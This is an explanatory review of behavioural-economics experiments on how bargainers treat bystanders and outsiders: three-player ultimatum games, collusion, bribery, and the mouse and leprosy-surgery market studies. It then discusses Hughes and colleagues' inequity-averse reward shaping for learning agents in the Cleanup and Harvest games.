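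Responders were more likely to reject a low offer when the payment after a rejection went to the bystander than when it went to the proposer. The difference was clear for payments of $5 and $10, and borderline for $0 ($p = 0.05$). An obvious explanation is that rejecting punishes a greedy proposer in the first game but rewards the proposer in the second.

The other main result is that when the proposer divided the money between the other two players, responders rejected low offers more often if the proposer's payment was $0 than if it was $5 or $10. Wanting to punish or reward the proposer's intentions does not explain the rejections at $0. The proposer gets nothing in that case whatever the responder does, so a responder with only that motive would have no reason to turn down money.

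These rejections hurt only the responder and the bystander, who would have received most of the $10. A Fehr–Schmidt responder with a high enough $\alpha$ would reject because they dislike falling behind the bystander. Some responders may instead have been protesting the proposer's choice, even though rejecting cost the proposer nothing. Any responders who rejected out of envy took the bystander into account, but to the bystander's disadvantage.

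When the bystander was to receive the payment, responders were about as likely to reject at $10 as at $0, which fits Kagel and Wolfe's results. But responders rejected more often at $5, which none of the models predicts. A Charness–Rabin responder, for example, should become steadily more willing to reject as the payment rises, because rejecting then destroys less money. Everyone played these versions in the order $10, $0, $5, so experience may explain the higher rejection rate at $5 better than the amount does.

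When proposers stood to get $5 or $10 from a rejection, they offered the responder about $2 less on average than when they stood to get nothing, and more than half of their offers were $1. Presumably they hoped to provoke a rejection, but responders mostly accepted the dollar. When the payment went to the bystander, its size did not affect offers.

### Differences between responders

Some responders may care about the third player while others don't, and average rejection rates could obscure this difference. Riedl and Výrašteková (2002), in *Social Preferences in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments*, looked for such groups among 44 responders in Vienna. In their game, a proposer divided 3,000 points, worth about $20, with two responders, and either responder could reject. One responder's rejection can therefore change what the other gets, although the other also has a veto and so is not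 a bystander.

For each of three versions of the game, the responders marked every offer they would accept on a grid that showed their own amount and the other responder's. A responder who rejected an offer always lost their own share and left the proposer with nothing. Depending on the version, the other responder also got nothing, kept the share the proposer had offered them, or received both responders' shares. The table shows how many responders followed each rule.

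| Rule for accepting | Other gets nothing | Other keeps own share | Other gets both shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only own amount | 22 | 25 | 23 |
| Settles for less if the other gets more | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Demands more if the other gets more | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Accepts only nearly equal splits | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Mixed or unclassified | 3 | 4 | 6 |

About half of the responders ignored the other responder's amount. Riedl and Výrašteková describe those who settled for less when the other got more as altruistic, but someone who only resented the proposer would do the same, since more for the other responder means less for the proposer. Riedl and Výrašteková derive the same behavior from a model of pure spite in which the responder resents the proposer more than they resent the other responder.

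Some responders demanded more when the other responder got more. Dislike of the proposer can't explain this, because the offers they rejected left the proposer with less. They must have been comparing themselves with the other responder. This group is small, but it offers clearer evidence than the supposed altruists do that some people take a third player into account, in this case as a rival.

In Riedl and Výrašteková's Vienna experiment, responders accepted 55 percent of the possible offers when a rejection left the other responder with nothing, 55 percent when the other responder kept their own share, and 63 percent when the other responder got both shares. The increase to 63 percent was significant and suggests that people are less willing to reject an offer if doing so makes another player richer. Kagel and Wolfe found little sign of such an effect. One difference is that the extra money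 in Vienna came out of the rejecting responder's own share, while Kagel and Wolfe's prize came from the experimenters. Riedl and Výrašteková speculate that people dislike handing over money they already think of as theirs.

Another possible explanation is that each responder hoped the other would pay to punish the proposer. Riedl and Výrašteková doubt this, because acceptance should then also have risen when the other responder kept their own share. But all participants played the versions in the same order, so practice could also explain the increase.

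The formulas predicted individual behavior poorly. Across all three versions, six responders behaved as both the selfish and basic Charness–Rabin models predict, one behaved as ERC predicts, and nobody behaved as Fehr–Schmidt predicts. This test is demanding because a responder had to follow the predicted rule in every version. The most common consistent pattern, followed by 18 responders, was to set a minimum acceptable amount in each version and ignore the other responder.

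Riedl and Výrašteková cite another experiment, by Knez and Camerer, in which a proposer played ultimatum games with two responders at once. About half of the participants showed signs of comparing themselves with the other responder. Whether rejecting an offer costs responders money probably matters too. According to *Simultaneous but independent ultimatum game*, responders often reject offers that give a dummy player more than half of the money when the decision doesn't affect the responders' own payoff.

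### Anger at the proposer and envy of the third player

In most of these games, a responder has only one way to reject, so it is hard to tell whose payoff they want to reduce. In *Responder Feelings in a Three-Player Three-Option Ultimatum Game*, Pfister and Böhm (2012) let responders accept the offer, reject it so that only the third player kept their share, or reject it so that only the proposer did. Responders lost their own share with either kind of rejection.

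In the first study, 127 students imagined six offers from a sum of €100. They accepted 46 percent of the offers, took the proposer's money in 50 percent of cases and took the third player's money in 4 percent. No real money was involved, so Pfister and Böhm ran a second study in which 118 students each responded to one offer from a sum of €20 and received what they chose. The experimenters invented the proposers but told the students that the proposers were real. In this study, 79 students accepted, 39 rejected at the proposer's expense, and nobody rejected at the third player's expense.

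Inequity aversion predicts the same choice of target as a wish to punish the proposer's intentions, so the choice doesn't establish that responders were punishing intentions. Suppose the proposer would get $p$ and the third player $t$. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, taking the proposer's money gives the responder a utility of $-\alpha t/2$, because only the third player then has more than the responder. Taking the third player's money gives $-\alpha p/2$. A responder with a positive $\alpha$ therefore prefers to take the third player's money only if the third player has more than the proposer.

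This was true of just one offer in the two studies, which gave €6 to the proposer, €5 to the responder and €9 to the third player. A Fehr–Schmidt responder would accept this offer, because accepting is worth $5 - 2.5\alpha$ and taking the third player's money is worth $-3\alpha$. The fact that responders didn't take the third player's money is therefore not evidence against the model. A better test would make the third player much richer than the proposer and give the responder very little.

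In the paid study, participants rated their anger at the proposer and their envy of the third player before making their decision. Anger rose with the gap between the proposer and the responder, and envy rose with the gap between the third player and the responder. Participants who were angrier or considered the offer less fair were more likely to reject it, but envy did not predict rejection. People apparently disliked the third player getting more but didn't act on the feeling.

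Pfister and Böhm suggest that this is because the third player was not responsible for the division, and that people find anger a more acceptable motive than envy. But the evidence that anger caused the rejections is only correlational. Anger accounted for only part of the relationship between the proposer's advantage and rejection, and it was no longer a significant predictor when Pfister and Böhm excluded the less realistic offers, which reduced the sample to 62 people.

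### Why responders neglect the bystander

One explanation for Kagel and Wolfe's results is that responders had a narrow reference group and compared themselves only with the proposer. If Y ignores Z, the two-player Fehr–Schmidt formula makes accepting (9, 3, 3) worth $3 - 6\alpha$ and rejecting worth 0. Y then rejects if $\alpha$ is above 0.5, whether Z gains $12 or loses $10. Fehr and Schmidt allow for other reference groups, but Kagel and Wolfe object that the models lose much of their appeal if researchers have to choose a new reference group for every game.

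Alternatively, responders may have been punishing the proposer for an unkind offer. In the linear reciprocity formula, where $\theta$ is the weight on the proposer's payoff, accepting is worth $3 + 9\theta$ and rejecting is worth 0. Y rejects if $\theta$ is below −1/3, again regardless of the prize. Kagel and Wolfe's data therefore can't separate the two explanations.

Bereby-Meyer and Niederle's data can't distinguish the two explanations either. Both predict that responders will reject more often when the bystander gets the payment than when the proposer gets it. Both also predict that responders will accept every offer when the proposer gets nothing whether they accept or reject, but responders rejected some of these offers. The simpler version of Charness and Rabin's model with reciprocity doesn't help, because it counts a move as misbehaviour only if it lowers the total or the lowest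 payoff, and proposers in these games could do neither.

Blount found that responders accepted lower offers from a computer that chose at random, which supports the idea that they reject to punish bad intentions, but her game had no bystander. One could repeat Kagel and Wolfe's game with a computer choosing X's offer at random. Responders who only want to punish bad intentions should stop rejecting, while those who compare themselves with X should reject as often as before.

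Responders may simply have forgotten about the bystander. Kagel and Wolfe made this less likely by quizzing everyone on what each player would get after a rejection, including the prize. In Pfister and Böhm's paid study, participants copied down all three shares and rated their envy of the third player before they decided, so they can hardly have overlooked that player. But someone who can answer a question about the bystander's payoff may still not think about it on receiving an insulting offer. The session in which the bystander lost $10 was meant to make the consequences harder to ignore, but it was too small to settle the question.

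No single explanation fits all the results. They would fit better with a mixed population, in which many responders consider only their own amount or the proposer's behaviour and a minority also resent a third player getting more. Bereby-Meyer and Niederle call for models that combine intentions with concern about the distribution of money. Even a combined model would need to explain why the third player seems to matter in some games but not in others.

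Bolton and Ockenfels accept that intentions have some influence, but consider them secondary to relative payoffs. In an earlier social dilemma experiment with Brandts, they found only weak, statistically insignificant evidence of reciprocity. Bolton and Ockenfels (2005), in *A stress test of fairness measures in models of social utility*, report an ultimatum experiment designed to test how distributional models measure fairness. The results contradicted that measure, but in the opposite direction from what models of reciprocal kindness imply.

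This is a fair warning against treating every failure of ERC as support for reciprocity. However, the revised reference point does not explain the rejections in Kagel and Wolfe's game. An equal split of $5 each was available there, so the revised model uses the same standard of fairness as the original and makes the same prediction.

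## Measuring whether people make deals that harm outsiders

A responder who rejects an offer may harm a bystander, as in Kagel and Wolfe's session where a rejection cost the bystander $10. Other bystanders, such as the customers of two firms that fix a price, lose when the bargainers agree. A bargainer who wants to spare them has to give up a profitable deal, and has no unfair proposer to be angry with.

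### Cooperating with a partner at an outsider's expense

Zhurakhovska (2014), in *Impartial Decision Makers and other Third Parties in Moral and Social Dilemmas*, describes an experiment that she ran with Engel at the University of Bonn. Pairs of players faced a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma modelled on a price-fixing cartel. Mutual cooperation paid each player €5 and mutual defection €2.45. If only one player defected, the defector got €10 and the cooperator nothing. In three of the four treatments, a passive outsider lost €0.30, €2.10 or €4.80, depending on the treatment, if at least one player cooperated. Everyone received €10 for turning up, which covered any loss. The instructions did not mention markets, since students might have avoided collusion just because it is illegal.

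The 140 active players who had an outsider then played a second version, in which the outsider lost money only if both players cooperated. Half of the 48 players without an outsider cooperated. The table shows how many players with an outsider cooperated.

| Outsider's loss | Loss if either player cooperates | Loss only if both cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| €0.30 | 35% | 21% |
| €2.10 | 20% | 23% |
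| €4.80 | 13% | 4% |

All of these rates except the 35 percent are significantly below 50 percent. Players might have cooperated less only because they expected their partners to do the same, so the experimenters paid them to guess how many others had cooperated. With these guesses held constant, the two larger losses in the first version still lowered cooperation by 21 and 32 percentage points.

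This is encouraging, but defecting also earns a player more money, whatever the partner does. The players who changed their behaviour gave up being kind to a partner, and they may have used the outsider as an excuse. The experiment doesn't show that they would have given up their own money to protect the outsider.

Another problem is that the treatment with 50 percent cooperation had no third person at all. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, adding an outsider changes the prediction even if nobody harms them. Suppose a player is sure that the partner will cooperate. With two players, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting is worth $10 - 10\beta$, so the player cooperates if $\beta$ is above 0.5. With an outsider who loses $h$ only if both cooperate, defecting is still worth $10 - 10\beta$, but cooperating is worth $5 - \frac{\beta}{2}(5+h)$. The player now cooperates only if

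$$\beta > \frac{10}{15-h}.$$

This threshold is 0.67 when $h$ is zero, and it rises to 0.68, 0.78 and 0.98 for the three losses. The drop from 50 to 21 percent with a loss of €0.30 could therefore be due to the outsider's presence rather than the harm. The further drop to 4 percent is better evidence that harm matters, although these players had already played the first version.

The version in which either player could cause the loss is harder to reconcile with the model. If the partner is sure to cooperate, the outsider loses $h$ anyway, so the size of the loss should not affect the player's decision. It can affect players who think their partner may defect, but they already have little reason to cooperate.

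Concern for outsiders does not always reduce cooperation. Zhurakhovska reports that in an earlier experiment by Engel and Rockenbach, groups of four repeatedly contributed to a common fund and did not contribute less when this made three passive outsiders worse off. Instead, they seemed to be trying to get further ahead of the outsiders. *Conspiracy Against the Public* (2018) explains why theory allows either result. People who care about outcomes should find it harder to collude when this hurts others, but the ties between insiders may be stronger when outsiders would gain from the collusion breaking down.

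Averages may also hide differences between people. *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities* (2022) used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation could harm a passive third party. The possibility of harm particularly affected the choices of guilt-averse women, who cooperated less often. Without it, men and women did not differ in how often they cooperated.

### Paying bribes that cost other people money

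Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999), in *An Experimental Bribery Game*, found no sign that harm to others made people less corrupt. One player acted as a firm and another as a public official, although the instructions called them only player 1 and player 2. The firm could offer the official between 0 and 9 talers, the experiment's currency, and paid a fee of 2 talers for making an offer. If the official accepted, the experimenters tripled the amount. The official then chose between two options, X and Y. Not counting any bribe, X paid each player 36 talers, while Y paid the firm 56 and the official 30.

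An official who cared only about the current round would always choose X, so the firm had to trust that a bribe would earn a favour. If the firm paid a bribe of 6 talers and the official chose Y, each ended up with 48 talers instead of 36. In the harmful treatment, each choice of Y also cost each of the 16 other people in the room 3 talers, so the pair gained 24 talers while the others lost 48 in total.

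Each treatment had 18 pairs, who stayed together for 30 rounds. The third treatment kept the harm to outsiders and added a risk of punishment. Each time an official accepted a bribe, there was a 0.3 percent chance that both players would lose all their earnings and have to stop playing.

| | No harm to others | Harm to others | Harm and risk of penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 4.58 | 4.52 | 2.93 |
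| Officials choosing Y | 64.5% | 65.0% | 43.8% |

Harm to outsiders had virtually no effect on bribery, while a small risk of being caught reduced it by about a third. Even a pair that exchanged bribes in all 30 rounds had only an 8.6 percent chance of being caught, and most players underestimated such risks.

It would be too hasty to conclude that the players ignored everyone else. A loss of 3 talers was worth less than 5 euro cents at the experiment's exchange rate. Zhurakhovska's outsiders lost between €0.30 and €4.80 from a single decision. A Fehr–Schmidt player who included everyone in their reference group could also have accepted the bribe. If all other pairs are honest, each briber gains 12 talers and ends up 15 ahead of 16 people, which changes their utility by

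$$12 - \frac{\beta}{17}\cdot 16 \cdot 15 \approx 12 - 14.1\beta.$$

This is positive unless $\beta$ is above 0.85, because the formula averages the gaps.

The outsiders were playing the same game and could cause the same harm. If all the other pairs exchange bribes of 6 talers for Y, each member of an honest pair that makes no offer gets 12 talers, while everyone else gets 27. If the honest pair joins in, everyone gets 24. A player who dislikes being behind therefore has another reason to be corrupt. Nobody learned what the other pairs had done, but players who suspected them of bribery could easily have justified doing the same.

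Zhurakhovska mentions a later bribery game by Abbink in which the victims were passive workers. Abbink again concluded that reciprocity between briber and official outweighed concern about fairness to others, so the outsiders' own guilt can't fully explain why players made deals that harmed them.

*Externality and framing effects in a bribery experiment* revisits these null findings and gets a different result. People offered fewer bribes when the losses to others were high and the instructions described petty corruption instead of an abstract game. They also accepted fewer bribes when the losses were higher, under either set of instructions. The lack of an effect in Bonn may therefore be due more to small losses and abstract instructions than to general indifference to outsiders.

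### Trading a mouse's life

Falk and Szech (2013) asked in *Morals and Markets* whether trading makes people care less about victims. Participants could save a mouse or take money and let it die. The mice were left over from animal experiments, and laboratories would otherwise have killed them. The experimenters carried out the decisions, and bought and looked after the mice that survived.

In the individual condition, each person chose between receiving €10 and saving a mouse's life. In the bilateral market, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. They repeated this for ten rounds. In the multilateral market, seven buyers and nine sellers could trade with one another.

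*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) reports that 46 percent of people in the individual condition accepted the €10, while 72 percent of sellers in the bilateral market were willing to trade for €10 or less. Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) gives 76 percent for the multilateral market, where sellers demanded only €5. Falk and Szech found only small differences between the conditions when people traded morally neutral goods, so bargaining doesn't simply make people accept less for anything they own.

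Falk and Szech conclude that markets make people more willing to harm third parties, but their conditions differed in other ways. People in the individual condition decided once, alone, about €10, while those in the bilateral market had ten rounds to bargain with someone over €20. *Morals and Markets*, a critique with the same title as the study, objects that more than one variable changed between treatments, and doubts that a laboratory can simulate a market or measure moral erosion at all.

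### Bargaining over a patient's surgery

Bartling and his co-authors tested how much these differences mattered. In their market condition, two students had three minutes to agree on how to split 20 Swiss francs. The experimenters donated 60 francs to pay for a leprosy patient's surgery in India only if the students failed to agree. This is a true bargaining experiment, because the students negotiate over a surplus that they can have only by depriving a third person of the donation.

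In the other condition, one student decided alone which of the 21 splits to accept, and a passive student received the rest. The sum, the number of people who could gain and the possible splits therefore matched those in the market. Some students made the decision once. Others made it in ten rounds, and the experimenters picked one round at random to count. The table shows how many students were willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

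| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41% | 69% |
| Two people bargain | 42% | 75% |

Bartling and colleagues reproduced Falk and Szech's result almost exactly when they compared one person deciding once with two people bargaining ten times. But when they held the number of rounds constant, bargaining made no significant difference. They conclude that repetition caused the original effect.

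Part of the effect of repetition arises because both studies classify people by the lowest amount they accepted in any round, so a person who plays ten rounds has ten chances to be classified as greedy. Using each student's median amount reduces both ten-round figures to 57 percent, which is still significantly above the one-round figures. The averages were stable across rounds, so students did not become steadily less moral. Among those who decided alone ten times, about 40 percent always gave the same answer, and they were no greedier than students who decided once. The others kept to a higher standard in some rounds than in others. Bartling and colleagues suggest that a generous decision may make people feel entitled to a selfish one later, but they do not claim to have established this.

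The students knew that taking the money was questionable. Bartling and colleagues paid a separate group of 62 people to guess how most others in their session would rate taking 20 francs instead of having the donation made. All but one guessed somewhat or very inappropriate. Yet in the one-round conditions, 56 percent of bargainers and 62 percent of those deciding alone were willing to accept some amount up to 20 francs.

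### Sharing responsibility and competing for deals

When two people must agree, each can tell themselves that the other is also responsible. Irlenbusch and Saxler, in *Social responsibility in market interaction*, identify this as a market feature that might weaken concern for outsiders. In Bartling and colleagues' one-round results, people who shared the decision behaved like those who decided alone, which is evidence against a large effect. But the lone decider also had an excuse, since taking the money usually helped the passive student, and the two excuses could have had similar effects.

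How a group reaches its decision may matter more than its size. Zhurakhovska describes an experiment by Ellman and Pezanis-Christou in which two-person firms chose a production strategy that affected a passive third person. Firms that averaged their members' choices were less likely to harm that person than firms that needed a consensus or had one member in charge. This is worrying for outsiders to ordinary deals, which need the consent of both sides. In principle, though, a consensus rule should help the outsider, because either member can refuse. For example, if 42 percent of people would accept an even split and each bargains with a random partner, both members would accept in only about 18 percent of pairs.

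Competition weakens this protection, because a willing buyer can find another seller. Falk and Szech's multilateral market had seven buyers and nine sellers, so two sellers could have refused every offer without saving a mouse if the other seven were willing to sell. A seller who realises this may decide that refusing is pointless. However, the share of willing sellers was only slightly higher than in the bilateral market, so the clearest effect of competition was on the price.

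In the mouse and leprosy experiments, bargainers could spare the victim only by making no deal. Many real bargainers could make a less profitable deal that harms nobody. Bartling and colleagues point to an experiment by Bartling, Weber and Yao that is closer to this situation, because the harm came from producing goods at low cost. Consumers in these markets showed less social concern than people who made comparable choices individually. Harmful production was also more common in Chinese markets than in Swiss ones, although people in the two countries showed similar concern outside the market. So the null result for bargaining over a donation does not show that markets in general preserve concern for outsiders. Measuring how much a harmless option protects outsiders would require running the same bargain with and without that option.

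### Weak concern, a narrow reference group or a rule against harm

People may accept a harmful deal because their $\beta$ is small or because they compare themselves only with the other bargainer. They may refuse one because they dislike being ahead of the victim or because they follow a rule against causing harm, regardless of how the money is divided.

The results of the leprosy experiment roughly fit ordinary values of $\beta$ combined with a broad reference group. If the surgery is valued at its cost, each bargainer gains 10 francs from an even split and the patient loses 60. The harm threshold $g(2-\beta)/\beta$ then implies that a bargainer accepts if $\beta$ is below about 0.29. This is true of 60 percent of Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population, but only about a third of the students whose $\beta$ Blanco and colleagues measured. In the experiment, 42 percent accepted an even split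 or less, which falls between those two shares. This is only a rough check, because the surgery may be worth far more to the patient than it costs.

A narrow reference group can't explain everyone's behaviour. A student who cared only about money and their standing relative to the other student would accept 10 francs each. But 38 percent of the students who decided alone and only once refused every split, including the even one. These students, at least, must have given some weight to the patient.

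Inequity aversion is harder to apply to the mouse experiment, because a mouse has no income to compare with one's own. *Markets Tempt* quotes Falk and Szech's finding that 27.1 percent of people in a price-list version refused to let the mouse die even for €50. Only larger offers could show whether these people followed a rule or valued the mouse's life at more than €50.

Such a rule may also depend on what counts as harm. Neither the mouse nor the patient lost anything they would have had without the experiment, since the mouse was going to die anyway and the patient had no claim to the donation. Someone who thinks it is wrong to hurt others, but not wrong to decline to rescue them, could have taken the money in both cases.

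A better test would again begin by measuring each person's $\beta$ in a two-player game. Then three people would each start with $50, and two of them would decide whether to accept deals that pay them $4 each and cost the third person $1, $10 or $40. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a person who expects the other bargainer to agree.

| Type of bargainer | Loss of $1 | Loss of $10 | Loss of $40 |
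|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.25, includes the outsider | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| β = 0.6, includes the outsider | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| Any β, ignores the outsider | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Rule against causing harm | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

With any $\beta$ below 1, a Fehr–Schmidt bargainer accepts a deal that costs the outsider less than it gains the bargainer, so someone who refuses the deal with the $1 loss must have some other motive. A person with a $\beta$ close to zero accepts all three deals even if they compare themselves with the outsider. But if someone with a $\beta$ of 0.6 accepts the deal with the $40 loss, the more likely explanation is that their reference group excludes the outsider. Having the same person choose between the same amounts for themselves and the outsider, with no other bargainer present, would show whether the partner's presence led them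 to leave the outsider out of the comparison.

An experimenter could test the rule against harm by keeping the final amounts the same and changing how the outsider comes to have less. In one version, the outsider holds $50 and loses $10 if the bargainers agree. In the other, the outsider holds $40 and receives $10 if they do not. Fehr–Schmidt, ERC and the basic Charness–Rabin formula predict the same decisions in both versions because these models depend only on final payoffs. A person whose rule forbids taking money but does not require giving it would refuse the first deal and accept the second.

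## Building inequity aversion into the reward of learning agents

In 2018, Hughes and colleagues adapted the Fehr–Schmidt formula for agents that learn over hundreds of steps, and later researchers have used their method as a baseline.

### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

The Fehr–Schmidt formula compares one final payoff per player, but a learning agent gets a reward after every action. Suppose agents A and B take turns eating apples, and each apple gives a reward of 1. At every step, one agent gets 1 and the other gets 0, so applying the formula step by step would always give a gap of 1, even though both agents eat the same amount over time. The gap would also be 1 if A ate an apple at every step and B never ate.

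Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a smoothed reward, a running total in which older rewards gradually fade. For agent $j$ at step $t$, it is

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t,$$

where $r_j^t$ is the reward from the environment and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The designer also chooses $\lambda$, and a smaller $\lambda$ makes old rewards fade faster. Agent $i$ then learns from the shaped reward

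$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \alpha\,\text{behind}_i^t - \beta\,\text{ahead}_i^t.$$

$\text{behind}_i^t$ is the sum of the gaps between agent $i$ and every agent with a higher smoothed reward, divided by the number of other agents. $\text{ahead}_i^t$ is the corresponding sum for agents with a lower smoothed reward, divided by the same number.

The last term of the formula in the original paper mistakenly subtracts agent $j$'s smoothed reward from itself. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) prints the correct version. The original paper's appendix also swaps the meanings of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

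Suppose $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.9 and both agents have an $\alpha$ of 5 and a $\beta$ of 0.05. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with these two weights. A eats an apple at steps 1 and 3, and B eats one at step 2.

| Step | Who eats | A's smoothed reward | B's smoothed reward | A's shaped reward | B's shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 0.950 | −5.000 |
| 2 | B | 0.9 | 1 | −0.500 | 0.995 |
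| 3 | A | 1.81 | 0.9 | 0.955 | −4.550 |

At step 3, A's smoothed reward is 0.9 × 0.9 + 1 = 1.81, and B's is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A is 0.91 ahead, so A's reward of 1 falls by 0.05 × 0.91. B eats nothing at this step and loses 5 × 0.91.

The gap settles at about 0.53 if the agents keep taking turns, but grows towards 10 if A eats at every step and B never does. Smoothing therefore leaves some penalty for harmless differences in timing, but it is small compared with the penalty for lasting inequality.

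The weights also have a larger effect than they appear to, because an agent is penalized for a gap at every step until the gap fades. Without discounting, a lead of one apple reduces the agent's total reward by $\beta(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots)$, or $10\beta$. A $\beta$ of 0.05 therefore works like a single penalty of 0.5 per apple, which is not far from the 0.38 that Blanco and colleagues estimated for people. If $\beta$ is above 0.1, an agent that is level with the others loses more than it gains by eating an apple, unless they soon catch up. With an $\alpha$ of 5, falling one apple behind reduces the total reward by 50.

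The method also needs a lot of information. Hughes and colleagues let every agent see every other agent's smoothed reward at every step. Bargainers with an inequity-averse reward would have to know what everyone in the comparison was earning.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested the shaped reward in two grid games, each with five agents that could see only a 15-by-15 window around themselves. In both games, an apple is worth 1 and agents can fine each other with a beam. If the beam hits, the agent that fired it loses 1 and the target loses 50. Neither loses anything if it misses.

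In Cleanup, apples grow in a field watered by a separate river. Waste builds up in the river and slows the growth of apples until none grow. Each episode starts with the waste just past this point, so nobody can eat until someone cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent has to leave the field to do it. Each agent therefore gets more reward by staying in the field while others clean, but if they all stay, none of them gets any.

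In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. At each step, an empty spot has a 5 percent chance of producing an apple if at least three others are nearby, 2 percent if two are and 0.5 percent if one is. An eaten apple with three neighbours therefore takes 20 steps on average to grow back, and one with a single neighbour takes 200. If agents eat all the apples in a patch, none ever grow back. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the group does best by leaving some apples alone, but each agent has an incentive to eat them before the others do.

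Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, where someone has to give something up to provide a benefit that everyone shares. Harvest is a commons dilemma, where people have to hold back from using up a shared resource. Hughes and colleagues tested whether both games put individual interests in conflict with the group's by changing the rules so that some agents had to cooperate and others had to defect, and then comparing their payoffs.

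### Which kind of aversion helps

The agents learned with an actor-critic method, in which a neural network both chooses actions and predicts future rewards. Hughes and colleagues compared agents with either kind of inequity aversion to plain learners, which used the same method but received only the rewards from the environment. The plain learners cooperated poorly in both games.

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
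|---|---|---|
| Dislike of being ahead (β) | Large improvement when all five agents have it | Small improvement when all five agents have it |
| Dislike of being behind (α) | No improvement | Large improvement, even when only one agent has it |

In Cleanup, in groups of five agents that disliked being ahead, two came to clean a lot of waste consistently. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because this produces apples for the others. The effect follows soon enough for the agent to discover the connection by trial and error. But the method needs enough agents of this type, since a selfish agent can stay in the field and eat the apples that their cleaning produces.

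In Harvest, whether an agent is ahead changes constantly with the arrangement of the apples, so the penalty for being ahead is a poor guide to sustainable behaviour. The penalty for being behind works better because it leads agents to fine those who eat too much. One agent with this penalty was enough to protect the apples for the whole group.

Such an agent has a strong incentive to fine any agent that is ahead of it, whether or not that agent has eaten too much. With an $\alpha$ of 5 and a $\gamma\lambda$ of 0.9, being one apple behind reduces its reward by 50 in total, while fining the other agent reduces it by 1 and leaves that agent far behind. This incentive helps the group in Harvest because the agents that get ahead are often those eating fastest. In Cleanup, fining a free rider doesn't directly make cleaning more attractive.

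Policing in Harvest is very wasteful. Each hit lowers the two agents' combined reward by 51, the value of 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues found that inequity-averse agents ate many more apples than plain learners but lost much of the gain to fines. They compare this with laboratory experiments in which people also give up a lot to punish each other. In Cleanup, the agents that disliked being ahead learned to cooperate without such losses.

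### Why the timing of the penalty matters

Hughes and colleagues explain these results mainly through credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier action caused a later reward. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gets a reward of 1 immediately, but no more apples will grow there for the rest of the episode. The agent takes hundreds of other actions while this loss accumulates, which makes it difficult to learn what caused it.

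Inequity aversion adds a penalty soon after an action. An agent that dislikes being ahead loses reward soon after it takes more than the others. An agent that dislikes being behind loses reward while another is overeating. This gives it a reason to fire at the offender right away, so the offender also suffers quickly. Neither agent has to understand what happens to the apples in the long run.

To test this explanation, Hughes and colleagues delayed the inequity penalty. The benefit of disliking being ahead disappeared in Cleanup, and effective policing in Harvest no longer emerged. This is good evidence that timing matters, and that adding the penalties to the agent's total reward is not enough. But it also means that the method depends on harmful actions creating inequality right away, since the agent otherwise gets no early penalty for damage that comes later.

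The appendix adds a simplified argument for large groups. Suppose that in the short term a cooperator gets $c$ and a defector gets a larger amount $d$, and that a share $s$ of the players cooperate. The average payoff is $d - s(d-c)$, so a defector is $s(d-c)$ above it. If a player who is ahead of the average loses $\beta$ times the difference, the defector ends up with

$$d - \beta s(d-c),$$

which is less than $c$ if $s$ is above $1/\beta$. With a $\beta$ of 2, for example, cooperating pays once more than half of the players do it.

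With a $\beta$ of 1 or less, cooperating is never worthwhile for an agent in this model, which seems to conflict with the best value of 0.05 in the experiments. Smoothing may explain this, because it penalizes an agent repeatedly for the same lead. If rewards arrive at a steady rate, the total weight is $\beta/(1-\gamma\lambda)$, so a $\beta$ of 0.05 is enough if $\gamma\lambda$ is above 0.95. Even then, nearly everyone has to cooperate unless $\gamma\lambda$ is well above 0.95, which fits the finding that there must be many agents of this type.

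The argument for making agents dislike being behind assumes that fines fall mainly on defectors. Hughes and colleagues support this by arguing that staying away from an agent that fines others may itself be cooperative in Harvest, and that agents that fine others avoid fining each other because of the risk of retaliation. Under this assumption, cooperating benefits an agent only while there are enough defectors to provoke many fines.

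Disliking being ahead can therefore sustain cooperation in a game where agents learn to cooperate early, which Hughes and colleagues say is true of Cleanup. Disliking being behind can start cooperation in a game where agents first learn to defect, as in Harvest.

### Limits and objections

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that agents that dislike being ahead are easy to exploit, because cooperation works only if the whole group has this motive. They also point out that their agents react to past outcomes rather than predictions, which causes problems in games where luck plays a large role. The designer also has to decide how many agents have each motive, and this choice matters more when the players have different opportunities.

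A conference reviewer of the paper by Hughes and colleagues asked what the method was for. If a designer controls all the agents, why not train them to maximise their joint reward? If the designer controls only some of them, making those agents dislike being ahead looks like a bad idea, because others can take advantage of them. And if the aim is to explain how such motives evolve, we need to know how well each type of agent does in a mixed group. The reviewer still recommended accepting the paper.

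In their supplement, Hughes and colleagues give three reasons for not using a joint reward. They wanted to study how cooperation emerges among individuals, and a joint reward would build cooperation in from the start. It also rewards agents for things they had no part in, a problem that grows with the size of the group. Finally, in a real application the designer may not know everyone's rewards, for example because of privacy. This last reason is hard to use as an argument for inequity aversion, since their own agents see everyone's smoothed rewards.

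Another reviewer objected that the paper had no theoretical results and that its choice of games and settings looked like "cherry-picking". After the authors replied, the reviewer accepted that the approach could apply to many problems, but still questioned why payoffs should be linear in the number of cooperators. That is a reasonable doubt about the appendix's argument, but the concern about the choice of games is more important, and other researchers' experiments provide some evidence on it.

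### How the method compares with later ones

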